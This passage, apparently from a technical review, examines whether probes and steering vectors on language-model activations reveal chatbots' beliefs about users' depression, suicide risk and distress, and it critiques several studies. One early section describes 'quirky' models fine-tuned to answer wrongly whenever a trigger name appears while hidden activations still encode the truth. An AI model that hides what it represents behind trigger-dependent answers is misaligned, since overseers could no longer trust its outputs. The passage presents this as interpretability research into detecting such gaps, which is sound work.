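| Probe mostly follows | Word-count classifier mostly follows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | The model's belief | Wording may account for both the model's answers and the probe's outputs |
| The model's belief | The clinician label, or neither | The probe reads something related to the model's answers that word counts miss |
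| The clinician label | The clinician label | The probe may have learned the wording that the clinician responds to |
| The clinician label | The model's belief, or neither | The activations contain information about the label that the model's answers don't reflect |

The main practical difficulty is that the label and the belief may rarely disagree. If they agree for 170 of 200 interviews, only 30 are left for the test. A probe that follows the belief in 20 of those 30 does so 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about 17 points, so it may be no better than chance. The 30 are also likely to include many borderline users, whom the clinician or the model could easily have judged differently. Keeping only confident ratings and consistent elicited beliefs makes the result clearer but shrinks the test set further.

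For a test of this kind, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it contained Bob. For example, with Bob in the prompt, they learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high and to call a review positive whenever it contained a word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

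Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts with Alice, where the model's answer matches the truth, and tested them on prompts with Bob. On questions where Alice's and Bob's answers differ, an AUC of 1 would mean that a probe always follows the truth, and an AUC of 0 would mean that it always follows the model's answer. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, but those in later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to give. The researchers therefore recommend comparing layers only on the kind of data the probe was trained on, and choosing the earliest layer where it does nearly as well as at the best one.

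In a harder version of the test, probes were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Over all the hard questions, the best method had an AUC of 0.79. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, so the best method recovered about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 92% of the gap for reviews but 49% for subtraction.

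For user states, these results weaken the case for treating a model's answer as its belief. A quirky model answers wrongly for Bob, but a probe trained on other data can still recover the right answer from its activations. Similarly, if a depression probe agrees with the clinician when the chatbot's multiple-choice answers don't, the chatbot may represent the user's depression but answer otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because Mallen and colleagues had trained each model to answer correctly for Alice, whereas a chatbot may never have inferred that a user is depressed. The probe may instead have combined cues in the activations that the chatbot had not combined.

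Later researchers have also tried to detect information represented inside a model but missing from its output, often with more elaborate tools than linear probes. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which cites the quirky models as a precedent, trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's internal states.

Choi and colleagues' work on gender comes close to a disagreement test on real users. Their filter kept only training examples where the revealed belief matched the stated attribute, but in PRISM the two often differ. When they agree, the decoder matches both or neither. So if its 73% agreement with the model's belief and its 61% agreement with reported gender come from the same conversations, the 12-point gap must come from users whose reported gender differs from the model's belief. For those users, the decoder matched the belief more often than the reported gender.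 If they made up 30% of all users and every label was "male" or "female", the decoder matched the belief for 70% of them and the reported gender for 30%.

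## Does steering show that the model uses what the probe finds?

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its replies change as predicted. Barez and colleagues note that recent studies have used such interventions to check the directions that probes find.

### Adding, erasing and tracing a direction

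Steering adds a vector to the activations:

h′ = h + N·v

Here h is the activation vector, v is a direction and N sets the steering strength. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from a difference of class means, such as the average activation for users labelled "depressed" minus the average for everyone else. If the chatbot's replies depend on this direction, steering a neutral conversation towards "depressed" should make the replies gentler.

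A change in the probe's own output is not evidence that the model uses what the probe finds. Suppose a probe's total for a user is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27, and its weight vector has length 0.5. Steering with N = 8 adds 8v to the activation, where v is the weight vector scaled to length 1. This adds 8 × 0.5 = 4 to the total and raises the probability to 0.95, even if no later layer uses the direction.

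Erasure removes information instead. The simplest version, for a v of length 1, is:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

After the component along v is removed from each activation, v·h′ is 0 for every user, so a probe along v can't tell users apart. Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021, which erases directions that a linear probe has located. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), they then measured how the model's performance changed to estimate how much the erased information had contributed.

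Erasing one direction may not be enough, because a newly trained probe may find the same information along another. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) calculates a single edit after which no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. But the later layers of a language model aren't linear, so they may still recover information that linear probes can't.

Causal mediation analysis traces an effect from the user's words through the activations to the reply. Suppose a chatbot recommends hotels that are $80 cheaper on average when "I'm short of money" is added to a message. The researcher then leaves the sentence out and moves the activations along the direction v as far as the sentence would have moved them. If the average price falls by $60, the direction accounts for roughly three quarters of the effect.

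Steering can show that a change along v is enough to change the replies. Erasure can show that the replies depend on something along v, though that may be a correlated property, such as tiredness, rather than depression. Mediation goes further than both because it tests whether what users write affects the replies through v.

### Steering with TalkTuner's probes

The TalkTuner paper steered Llama-2-Chat-13B with the weight vectors of its probes, at layers 20 to 29 with a strength of 8. For each attribute, the model answered 30 questions with pairs of replies steered towards different values of the attribute. GPT-4 correctly matched the replies in each pair to the values in 93% to 100% of cases for the control probes and in 80% to 93% for the reading probes.

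Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on average, and would get 24 or more of 30 right only about once in 1,400 attempts. The replies therefore differed in ways that GPT-4 associated with the attributes. Since GPT-4 was the judge, a success means that the replies matched how GPT-4 predicts a chatbot would answer an older user, for example.

The reading probes read user attributes more accurately than the control probes, but they steered no better on any attribute. The gap for a single attribute was at most six questions out of 30, so chance may explain part of it. Another likely reason is that the control probes were trained on activations from just before the model starts its reply, while the reading probes were trained on activations from the end of TalkTuner's added sentence, where the model is about to name an attribute such as age. A direction that makes the word "adolescent"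 more likely is not necessarily the one that changes the model's advice.

The success rates don't show what a random vector would have scored, which might not be 50%. Suppose a random vector makes replies simpler when the researcher adds it and more complicated when they subtract it. GPT-4 might match the simpler reply to the less educated user nearly every time, which would give a score near 100% or near 0%, depending on which direction the researcher had labeled "educated". The average over many random vectors would be 50%, but a single one could easily score 80%. However, both sets of probes changed replies in the intended direction for all four attributes, which random vectors would seldom do.

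In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen and colleagues used a mediation analysis. They first measured how attributes in the user's input changed the probes' readings, then steered the activations and measured how replies to 120 requests changed. They report that editing the model's representation of the user had the same effects as stating the attribute in the prompt. When they gradually raised the user's socioeconomic status in that representation, the prices of the items the model suggested gradually rose too.

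The gradual rise in prices is better evidence than a single before-and-after difference, because steering that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to raise prices steadily. The comparison with stated attributes matters too, because the two steps connect only if steering changes the activations in about the same way as users' own words do. But an explicit statement is an unusually strong cue, so the result may not hold for users who only hint at their income. Chen and colleagues say only that the analysis "suggests" a causal role.

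### Steering elicited beliefs

Holmov and colleagues steered with differences of class means instead of probe weights. To change a belief from "male" to "female", for example, they subtracted the average user vector for "male" from the average for "female", scaled the result to length 1 and wrote it into the activations with the matrix B. They did this for 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations per pair, and counted how many of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user flipped. For comparison, they repeated the test with differences of class means from the raw activations and with random vectors.

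| Model | Difference of user vectors | Difference of raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

User vectors flipped half of Qwen's answers, but random vectors flipped more than a quarter, so steering Qwen is less precise than it would look without the last column. For OLMo, steering with raw activations had a higher average flip rate than random steering but did not reliably beat it in a stricter test of individual cases.

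Random vectors may flip so many answers partly because the pushes are large. Holmov and colleagues tried a range of strengths and kept the one that flipped the most answers while leaving no more than 15% of the questions unanswered. For Llama and OLMo, the strongest pushes were about twice as long as the average activation vector, which probably produced activations unlike those of any real conversation.

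Some answers could also flip after a change of only a few percentage points, because the test included any conversation in which the model's preferred answer led the next one by at least five points. The average change in probability was slightly larger for Qwen (0.34) than for Llama (0.31), even though far fewer of Qwen's answers flipped.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar pattern with factual questions. When they steered Llama towards "unknown" on questions it had answered wrongly, abstentions rose by 44 percentage points if its answers had been inconsistent when asked repeatedly, but by only five points if it had kept giving the same wrong answer. A random vector with the same side effect raised abstentions on the inconsistent questions by seven points. A flip rate for beliefs about users therefore needs to be broken down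 by the model's initial confidence.

Steering one attribute in Llama also changed 37% of the answers about the other 12, nearly three times the rate at which random vectors flipped the attribute they were meant to change. Some of this is expected, because a model that infers a higher income may reasonably infer more education. But four of the attributes, including trust in AI and the user's intent, had almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means identical directions). A vector named "more trusting" is then also a vector for "better intentions", and its name depends on which question the researchers chose. A "depressed" direction could likewise coincide with "tired" or "young", and steering with it might make a chatbot gentler because the chatbot treats the user as younger.

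The multiple-choice answers are also a limited test because Holmov and colleagues trained B to change the answers to these same questions, so a high flip rate partly shows that the training worked. Replies that the training didn't target are better evidence. In one published example, changing the inferred income from middle to low made the travel recommendations more affordable. The effect of inferred intent on refusals also counts, because steering gender had no more effect than a random vector.

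A steering test for depression would need several controls:

| Control | Result that would weaken the case for a "depressed" direction |
|---|---|
| Steer along many random vectors of the same length | Replies often become just as gentle |
| Steer along the direction for an unrelated attribute, such as nationality | Replies become just as gentle |
| Measure beliefs about other attributes after steering | Beliefs about age or income change as much as beliefs about depression |
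| Measure the model's predictions on unrelated text | The predictions change a lot, so the push disrupts the model generally |

The same judge should score the first two controls and the main test without knowing which vector produced which reply. Otherwise, a judge who expects gentleness may rate replies as gentler than they are.

### Good probes can be poor steering vectors

Holmov and colleagues found that raw activations were slightly better than the user vectors for reading beliefs but much worse for changing them. Such gaps arise partly because a probe has to separate the classes despite everything else that varies between conversations, which steering doesn't have to do.

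Suppose one activation rises with low mood and message length, while a second rises only with length. Subtracting the second from the first isolates mood, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). If depressed users write messages of average length, the class means differ only in the first activation, and their difference is (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights also lowers the second activation, so later layers receive a signal that the message was shorter, which is unrelated to mood.

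Sadeghi and Becker compared a series of directions between these two extremes:

v = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to a length of 1

Δμ is the difference of class means, Σ describes how activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, v is almost the same as Δμ. As λ gets smaller, v corrects more for this variation, as the probe in the example does for length. The experiments tested the directions on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. The strength of each direction was adjusted until all had the same average effect on predictions for unrelated sentences, so that none could win just by disrupting the model more.

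The best directions for reading had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of class means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of class means than the best probes were. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of class means.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference of class means, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for reading and steering. They also calculated the directions from a formula instead of training them, so a probe trained on a few hundred interviews could behave differently.

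*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tested linear probes on a toy language model. Probes without regularisation read the target accurately but failed when researchers used the probes' directions to intervene on the model, even though the training data covered every possible case. Probes with a penalty on large weights mostly passed the intervention tests, provided that the researchers had chosen the penalty by testing interventions. Researchers who tune a depression probe only for held-out accuracy therefore may not get a direction that works for steering.

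A probe can also combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true-or-false probe on Gemma 2 9B into features from a sparse autoencoder. It ranked the features by their contribution to the probe and by their influence on the model's answers, and the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked highly in both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The features that mattered only to the probe mainly affected the probe's output.

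### Success through an unused pathway

Even a successful intervention may work in a way that the model normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023, and a simplified version of their argument needs only three activations. In every ordinary conversation, the first and third are 1 if the user seems low and 0 if not, while the second is always 0. Later layers ignore the first activation and calculate:

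gentleness of the reply = 2 × second activation + third activation

| Direction v | Accuracy of a probe along v | Change in gentleness when v is added |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 100% | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 100% | +1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 100% | +2 |

All three directions read the user's apparent mood perfectly, and steering along the last has the largest effect on the replies. But that direction reads mood from the first activation, which the model never uses, and affects the replies only through the second, which never changes in an ordinary conversation.

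Erasing this direction wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would appear to depend on it. For a user who seems low, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the gentleness is 1. Erasing (1, 1, 0) changes the activations to (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the gentleness falls to 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0.

In this example, the difference of class means is (1, 0, 1). Its second component is zero, so adding it changes the replies only through the third activation, which the model uses. Steering is more likely to mislead when researchers train a vector or matrix to change the model's output, as Holmov and colleagues did with their matrix B, because training favours any pathway that works. Depending on the model, B outperformed random matrices for 62 to 85 of the 86 pairs of values, but it would also have done so if training had found an effective pathway that the model does not normally use.

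In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the original paper's definition of an illusion also covers explanations that are intuitively correct. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. Even without settling this dispute, researchers can reduce the uncertainty by checking whether the steered activations stay within the range that ordinary conversations produce. In the example, a second activation of 1 would be an obvious warning.

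### When steering has no effect

If steering along a probe's direction doesn't change the replies, the model may still use the information. The direction may work poorly for steering, as with the truthfulness probes, or the researcher may have steered at the wrong layer.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in models that accept text, sound and images. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound and images transferred best to text at the last of the model's 28 layers. The researchers steered the model towards joy and used a separate classifier to estimate the probability that its text was joyful.

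| Layers steered | Change in probability of joy | Change with a random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer, where probes transferred best | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Layer 18 | +0.15 | −0.07 |
| Layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.55 | −0.10 |

A researcher who steered only where the probes worked best would have wrongly concluded that the emotion direction had no effect on the model's output. The paper reports a roughly 26-fold gap in steering effect, but that figure compares steering at four layers with steering at one. The ratio between the two single layers is about seven, and with only 30 prompts, the effect at layer 18 was not clearly different from zero. The best layer for probing was also not always later than the best layer for steering, since it was earlier in one of the three models.

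This experiment changed the emotion in the model's own text, which is different from its belief about the user's emotion. A chatbot steered towards "sad" might write sadly instead of consoling a sad user. Researchers could miss the effect of the steering if they scored only whether the replies were consoling. If they scored only sadness, they could mistake a change in the chatbot's tone for a change in its belief about the user.

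The activations that probes decode best and those that most affect the model's answer can also belong to different parts of the input. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the activations for the objects affected the answer, although probes decoded the count from them poorly. In the last layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the same parts of the image, but changing those activations didn't affect the answer.

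Steering can also fail to show that a model uses information when that information is duplicated. Suppose a chatbot replies gently if either of two activations is high, and both are high for a user who seems depressed. Lowering or erasing only one won't change the reply, even though the model uses both. Researchers would have to change both at once to see an effect.

A positive control shows whether a test could have detected an effect. For example, a researcher could take the activations from a conversation in which the user says that they are depressed and insert them into a neutral one at the same layer. If the replies still don't change, the layer, the requests or the way of scoring replies is unsuitable, and the failure of the probe's direction means little. If they do change, the failure is more informative, but only about that direction at that layer and strength, because the model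 might use the information in another way.

### Steering doesn't test the label

Steering tests the link between a direction v and the model's behaviour. It can't show that a clinician's label was true of the user. The label helps to determine v, but neither the label nor the user appears in the steering formula, h′ = h + N·v. Researchers can run the whole test without real users, as TalkTuner's developers could with role-played ones.

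A direction can pass the steering test even when some of the labels behind it are wrong. Suppose raters label everyone who mentions poor sleep as depressed, including a contented night-shift worker who sleeps badly, and a researcher derives v from their labels. Steering along v might make the chatbot suggest a regular bedtime and ask kindly how the user is coping. A judge could identify these replies as written for a depressed user every time, and random vectors might have no such effect.

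Steering works just as well when the model misclassifies the user's state. If a researcher steers the model's activations away from the "depressed" direction during the contented playwright's conversation and the model stops consoling him, this is good evidence that the consolation depended on that direction, even though he was not depressed.

A direction that fails every steering test may still predict the user's state. If a probe identified the cheerful woman as depressed from information that no later layer uses, its output wouldn't explain why the chatbot replied gently, but a clinic could still use it to decide whom to call. Steering can't show how often the probe is right. For that, the clinic would have to compare the probe's output with better evidence about the users, such as careful interviews.

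## What have probes for depression and suicide risk shown so far?

Probes for depression and suicide risk have mostly predicted labels given to a piece of writing, not to its author. They show that activations differ between, for example, posts about self-harm and posts about a football match, but it is harder to show that activations differ depending on whether the writer is depressed.

### Depression in passages of text

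Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, studied Gemma-3-27B-PT, a 62-layer model without the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They took 51 symptom descriptions from six clinical sources, including the DSM-5 and the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. One psychiatrist sorted the descriptions into mood, somatic (bodily) symptoms and suicidality, and another checked the sorting. They then compared the distances between the three groups with the distances within them at every layer, and chose layer 21 without using any test passages.

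They didn't train a logistic probe. Instead, they averaged the activations for each symptom group, and did the same for nine cheerful or hopeful passages from sources such as Tolstoy and the US Constitution:

depression direction = average of the three symptom vectors − average for the positive passages

A text's score is the cosine similarity between this direction and the text's average activation vector. On 423 new depressive passages and 423 descriptions of happy moments, the AUC was 0.789.

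The researchers had labels for passages rather than patients. Of the depressive passages, 57 came from William Styron's memoir of his depression, 172 from a textbook and 194 from Reddit posts in which a psychologist had labelled the symptoms. A textbook sentence about the cognitive deficits of depressed people describes depression but does not come from a depressed author, so there is no user state to detect.

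The comparison texts also make the result hard to interpret. A direction that distinguished unpleasant text from pleasant text would separate these passages from happy moments without representing depression. The happy moments with the highest depression scores were "Their sore throat cleared up" and "They went shopping", which are emotionally flat rather than depressed. Zhu and colleagues describe the direction as a valence gate, a filter for emotional tone, and say it can't reliably classify single passages. A more clinical test would compare depressed people with people who are grieving, angry or physically ill.

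In a pilot, the descriptions from one clinical source stood apart because they were bullet points. To remove such superficial cues, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 rewrite every text as plain prose about a third person. But they report no text-only baseline. A fair one would be a word-count classifier trained on the same 60 passages that produced the direction. With so few examples, the direction might well beat it.

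The study also scored each passage for the three kinds of symptom, by finding the mixture of symptom vectors closest to the passage's average activation vector:

passage ≈ β₁ × mood + β₂ × somatic + β₃ × suicidality

These are the median coefficients for the new passages:

| Clinician's label for the passage | Mood (β₁) | Somatic (β₂) | Suicidality (β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
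| Somatic | −0.64 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Suicidality | −0.74 | 0.34 | 1.40 |

In each column, the median is highest for passages with the matching label, which is the agreement with clinicians that the researchers report. But in each row, the highest median is for suicidality, so treating a passage's largest coefficient as its main symptom would classify a typical passage about low mood as suicidal. The medians in each row add up to about 1, probably because the three symptom vectors are nearly parallel. The coefficients therefore show which symptom a passage most resembles relative to other passages, not how severe the symptoms are.

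The type of source may explain part of the agreement. All 141 mood passages came from the two books, while 106 of the 141 suicidality passages came from Reddit. Comparing the coefficients within each source would show how much of the difference remains.

### Self-harm and suicide risk in posts

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained logistic probes on the last token of social media posts. They used four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and two existing datasets whose labels describe the content of the post. The best probes were in the last or second-to-last layer.

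| Model | AUC on X-Sensitive (400 posts) | AUC on SH-Detection (600 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Switching from X-Sensitive to SH-Detection raised the AUC by 0.14 to 0.22, more than changing the model did. An AUC such as 0.97 therefore depends on the posts and labels as well as the model. The researchers attribute the gap between the datasets to figurative language in X-Sensitive and cleaner labels in SH-Detection.

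The probes seem to rely on vocabulary, judging by their mistakes on X-Sensitive. The false alarms were mainly mental health advocacy, posts that open with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The missed posts often used metaphor or referred to pop culture. A classifier based on word frequencies would probably make similar mistakes, but the study doesn't include one. The study also split the data by post, so the same person's posts could appear in both the training and test sets.

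Li, Li and Gao (2026) did split their data by user in *Beyond Final-Token Classification*. The data come from a public competition and consist of 1,635 Reddit posts by 153 users. Each post is labelled with one of four risk levels: Indicator, Ideation, Behavior or Attempt. The organisers based these levels on a clinical scale. The "Attempt" label classifies a post and doesn't indicate a recorded suicide attempt. The paper doesn't describe who assigned the labels.

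The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on the task, so the labels had shaped the activations before any probe read them. For each post, they gave the model a definition of each risk level and asked whether the post fitted it. A logistic probe scored each level from the activation vector at the answer position in the last of the 64 layers, and the highest-scoring level became the prediction. As with TalkTuner's added sentence, the question may have led the model to compute what the probe detected.

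The researchers used one group of users to choose the layer and the regularisation, and tested the probe on two other groups. The probe's weighted F1, which gives common risk levels more weight, was 0.8372, compared with 0.8237 for the model's own yes-or-no answers. The probe's recall for "Attempt" posts was 74%, compared with 67% for the model's answers, a difference of about five posts out of 73.

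The 95% interval for the gain in weighted F1 runs from 0.001 to 0.026. It is probably too narrow, because the researchers resampled posts as if they were independent, although each user wrote about eleven on average. The probe uses the same vector from which the model computes its own answer, so the gain suggests that a different cutoff or weighting fits these labels better, not that the model contained hidden information about the users' risk.

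The probes barely changed the full competition system's risk predictions. Li and colleagues submitted a cautious version that could only change "Indicator" to "Ideation", and only when three probes agreed by a clear margin. It changed the prediction for one row of the test set. They describe the information as "predictively accessible" and say that showing that the model uses it would require control tasks and interventions.

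### Questionnaire scores from real people

*Metareasoning constraints couple narratives, affect and cognition* (Onysk and Huys, 2025) used labels for the people themselves. Participants recruited online answered eight open questions about their symptoms, writing at least 30 words for each, and then filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Onysk and Huys used data from 706 of them to train and test a supervised sparse autoencoder, which, unlike an ordinary one, also learns to predict questionnaire scores from its features. This method is more complicated than a linear probe but tests the same idea.

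For people who weren't in the training data, predicted and actual scores on the questionnaire's items correlated at about 0.6 or higher. This may be close to the highest achievable correlation, because people's own item scores correlate at only 0.55 to 0.73 when they repeat the questionnaire after two weeks, although some of the difference between their scores reflects real change.

The task was unusually easy in one respect, because the researchers based the open questions on the questionnaire. Participants described their mood or energy in words, then rated the same symptom a few minutes later. A person asking a chatbot for a recipe gives far less evidence of their symptoms. The wording alone might also predict most of the scores, but the study has no word-count baseline. Gemma 2 9B could fill in the questionnaire from people's answers without any training on the task, with item correlations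 of 0.56 to 0.78.

Onysk and Huys also steered Gemma along the features they had found, and for most questionnaire items this could make its answers on a participant's behalf more or less severe. This is evidence that those answers depend on the features, but it doesn't show that the features affect how a chatbot treats a user.

None of these studies trained an activation probe on DAIC-WOZ, which pairs Ellie's interviews with depression scores. The closest comparison is *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026), which combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring rules to make 880 automated raters. The study applied them to 189 interviews and compared their ratings with the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. The raters' AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75.

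Only 4% of the raters in Lin's study gave ratings that tracked depression scores significantly more closely than PTSD scores. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.84 in these interviews, so a future probe trained on either set would have difficulty separating depression from general distress.

The other obstacle is that a probe can learn from what the interviewer, Ellie, says. The raters had a median AUC of 0.59 when judging from her words alone, although classifiers trained on her prompts have done very well. Unlike the raters, a probe would have labelled interviews to learn from, which could show it which of her follow-up questions go with depression.

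A model's own rating can't simply replace the questionnaire either. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged as depressed changed by a median of 21 percentage points.

None of these studies used a later outcome as the label, so they provide no evidence that activations predict what will happen to a user. Zhu and colleagues say they validated nothing against diagnoses, treatment response or change over time.

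### Distress in conversations

In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) trained linear probes to detect a chatbot's estimate of its user's distress. The probes used several layers of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, at the last token of conversations cut off at different points. The labels came from another language model, which rated the distress in each conversation up to the cutoff as "none", "mild" or "moderate or worse". The combined predictions from the best layers had a macro-F1 of about 0.76.

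Star and colleagues argue that such a probe should match the chatbot's own representation of the user, whether or not people agree with it. But their labels are the teacher's ratings of the text, so the macro-F1 measures how well the activations predict those ratings, not how well the probe matches the chatbot's representation.

They then divided 469 Reddit posts into fragments and sent the fragments to the chatbots one at a time, reading the probes at every turn. As estimated distress rose, both chatbots gave fewer facts and explanations. This is only a correlation between the probe's output and the chatbots' behaviour. A fragment about a panic attack may raise the distress estimate and also need less explanation than a question about tax. The researchers acknowledge that an accurate probe doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe detects.

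*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) applied more of the checks, but its probes predicted the chatbot's style of reply, not the user's state. The study used 653 mental health prompts, each written in six versions, such as a personal message or a clinical note. The label recorded whether the reply was restrained or assumed more about the user's situation than the user had said.

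With shuffled labels, the probes scored 0.50 to 0.52, as expected when each test prompt is new. On a version of the prompts left out of training, they scored 0.73 to 0.83. A classifier that used only word counts from the prompts scored 0.89 to 0.94. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only the probes were tested on an unfamiliar version. But the probes also had an advantage, because they used activations from the end of the chatbot's reply, while the word counts came only from the prompt. The word-count result makes the probes' 0.83 much weaker evidence about the model's representations than it would otherwise seem.

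The same question applies to emotion probes. The probe in *From Encoding to Generation* did better than word counts, but its labels are for short descriptions of events, such as a stranger breaking a window with a football. Anger at such an event is not a clinical state and may pass within hours.

### A two-week label and a single token

A diagnosis of major depression requires symptoms that last at least two weeks, and the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks. A language model computes each activation vector at a single token, but the vector can contain information about a longer period if the text does. For example, attention can carry information from "I haven't slept properly since March" into the last token's vector. If the user mentions only a bad evening, neither the text nor the vector shows whether the past two weeks were bad.

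Suppose a depressed man and a woman who isn't depressed each talk to a chatbot ten times in two weeks. He sounds low in six conversations and she sounds low in two. If every conversation is labeled by whether the person is depressed, a probe that correctly detects the mood of each conversation will disagree with his label four times and with hers twice, so its measured accuracy will be 70%. The probe is scored as wrong six times only because the labels describe a person's state over two weeks rather than their mood in each conversation. Comparing how often each person sounds low would distinguish the man from the woman.

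In Onysk and Huys's second experiment, 553 people listened to diary entries describing high or low mood and then wrote a continuation. The autoencoder's score for low mood differed sharply depending on which diary they had heard. Participants' happiness at that moment also changed clearly, but their ratings of the past two weeks barely did (p = 0.048). A probe's output for the contented playwright would similarly depend on his monologue.

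*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports that the emotion in a user's prompt remained detectable in the activations for hundreds of tokens of the model's reply. A probe might therefore still output "sad" after the conversation has moved on to another topic.

The direction itself may also stop meaning the same thing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained logistic probes on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish factually correct answers from incorrect ones. They followed each yes-or-no question with "Yes" and then with "No", took the activations at the answer, and calculated a margin:

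margin = sum over questions of (probe's total for the correct answer − its total for the incorrect answer)

The margin is positive if the probe generally ranks the correct answers higher. It became negative after a user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. The researchers suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data.

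The retrained probe was more robust but still failed in some conversations. During a long discussion of whether the model was conscious, the probe still ranked answers about basic science correctly, but its ranking reversed for questions about the model's consciousness, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The ranking also reversed when the researchers replayed a conversation from a different model. In a script where two models argued about consciousness, the ranking switched back and forth depending on which side was being played. The changes were much smaller after a clearly fictional story, and the ranking changed little in a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

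Steering was also unreliable, since the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and caution against treating the changes as new beliefs.

They didn't test user states, so a depression direction may not reverse in the same way. But the readings that changed were those for the conversation's own topic, and a user's mood is often the topic. If a probe's output falls from 0.8 at the second turn to 0.3 at the fortieth, the user may feel better or may have changed the subject, or the direction may no longer track the same thing. Star and colleagues partly guard against this by training on conversations of different lengths. A stricter test would compare early and late turns for users whose state is known at both points.

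### Five checks compared

The table covers the five studies of depression, suicide risk or distress, and the study of reply style for comparison. "None" means the researchers reported no such check in their main account.

| Study | Who made the label, and from what | Split by user | Control task | Text-only floor | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (depression) | Psychiatrists and a psychologist, from passages; happy moments served as the comparison | No, but the test texts came from new sources | None | None | None |
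| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (self-harm) | Annotators of existing datasets, from single posts | No, split by post | None | None | None |
| Li and colleagues (suicide risk) | Annotators the paper doesn't describe, from posts | Yes | None | None; compared with the model's own answers | None |
| Onysk and Huys (depression scores) | The participants, from their own past two weeks | Yes | None | None; compared with a prompted model | Yes, changed the model's questionnaire answers |
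| Star and colleagues (distress) | A language model, from the conversation so far | Not stated | None | None | None |
| Bedoui and colleagues (reply style, not user state) | Annotators, from the chatbot's replies; a psychologist reviewed some | Not applicable; split by prompt | Shuffled labels only, at chance | Yes, higher than the probes | Yes, changed replies in several models |
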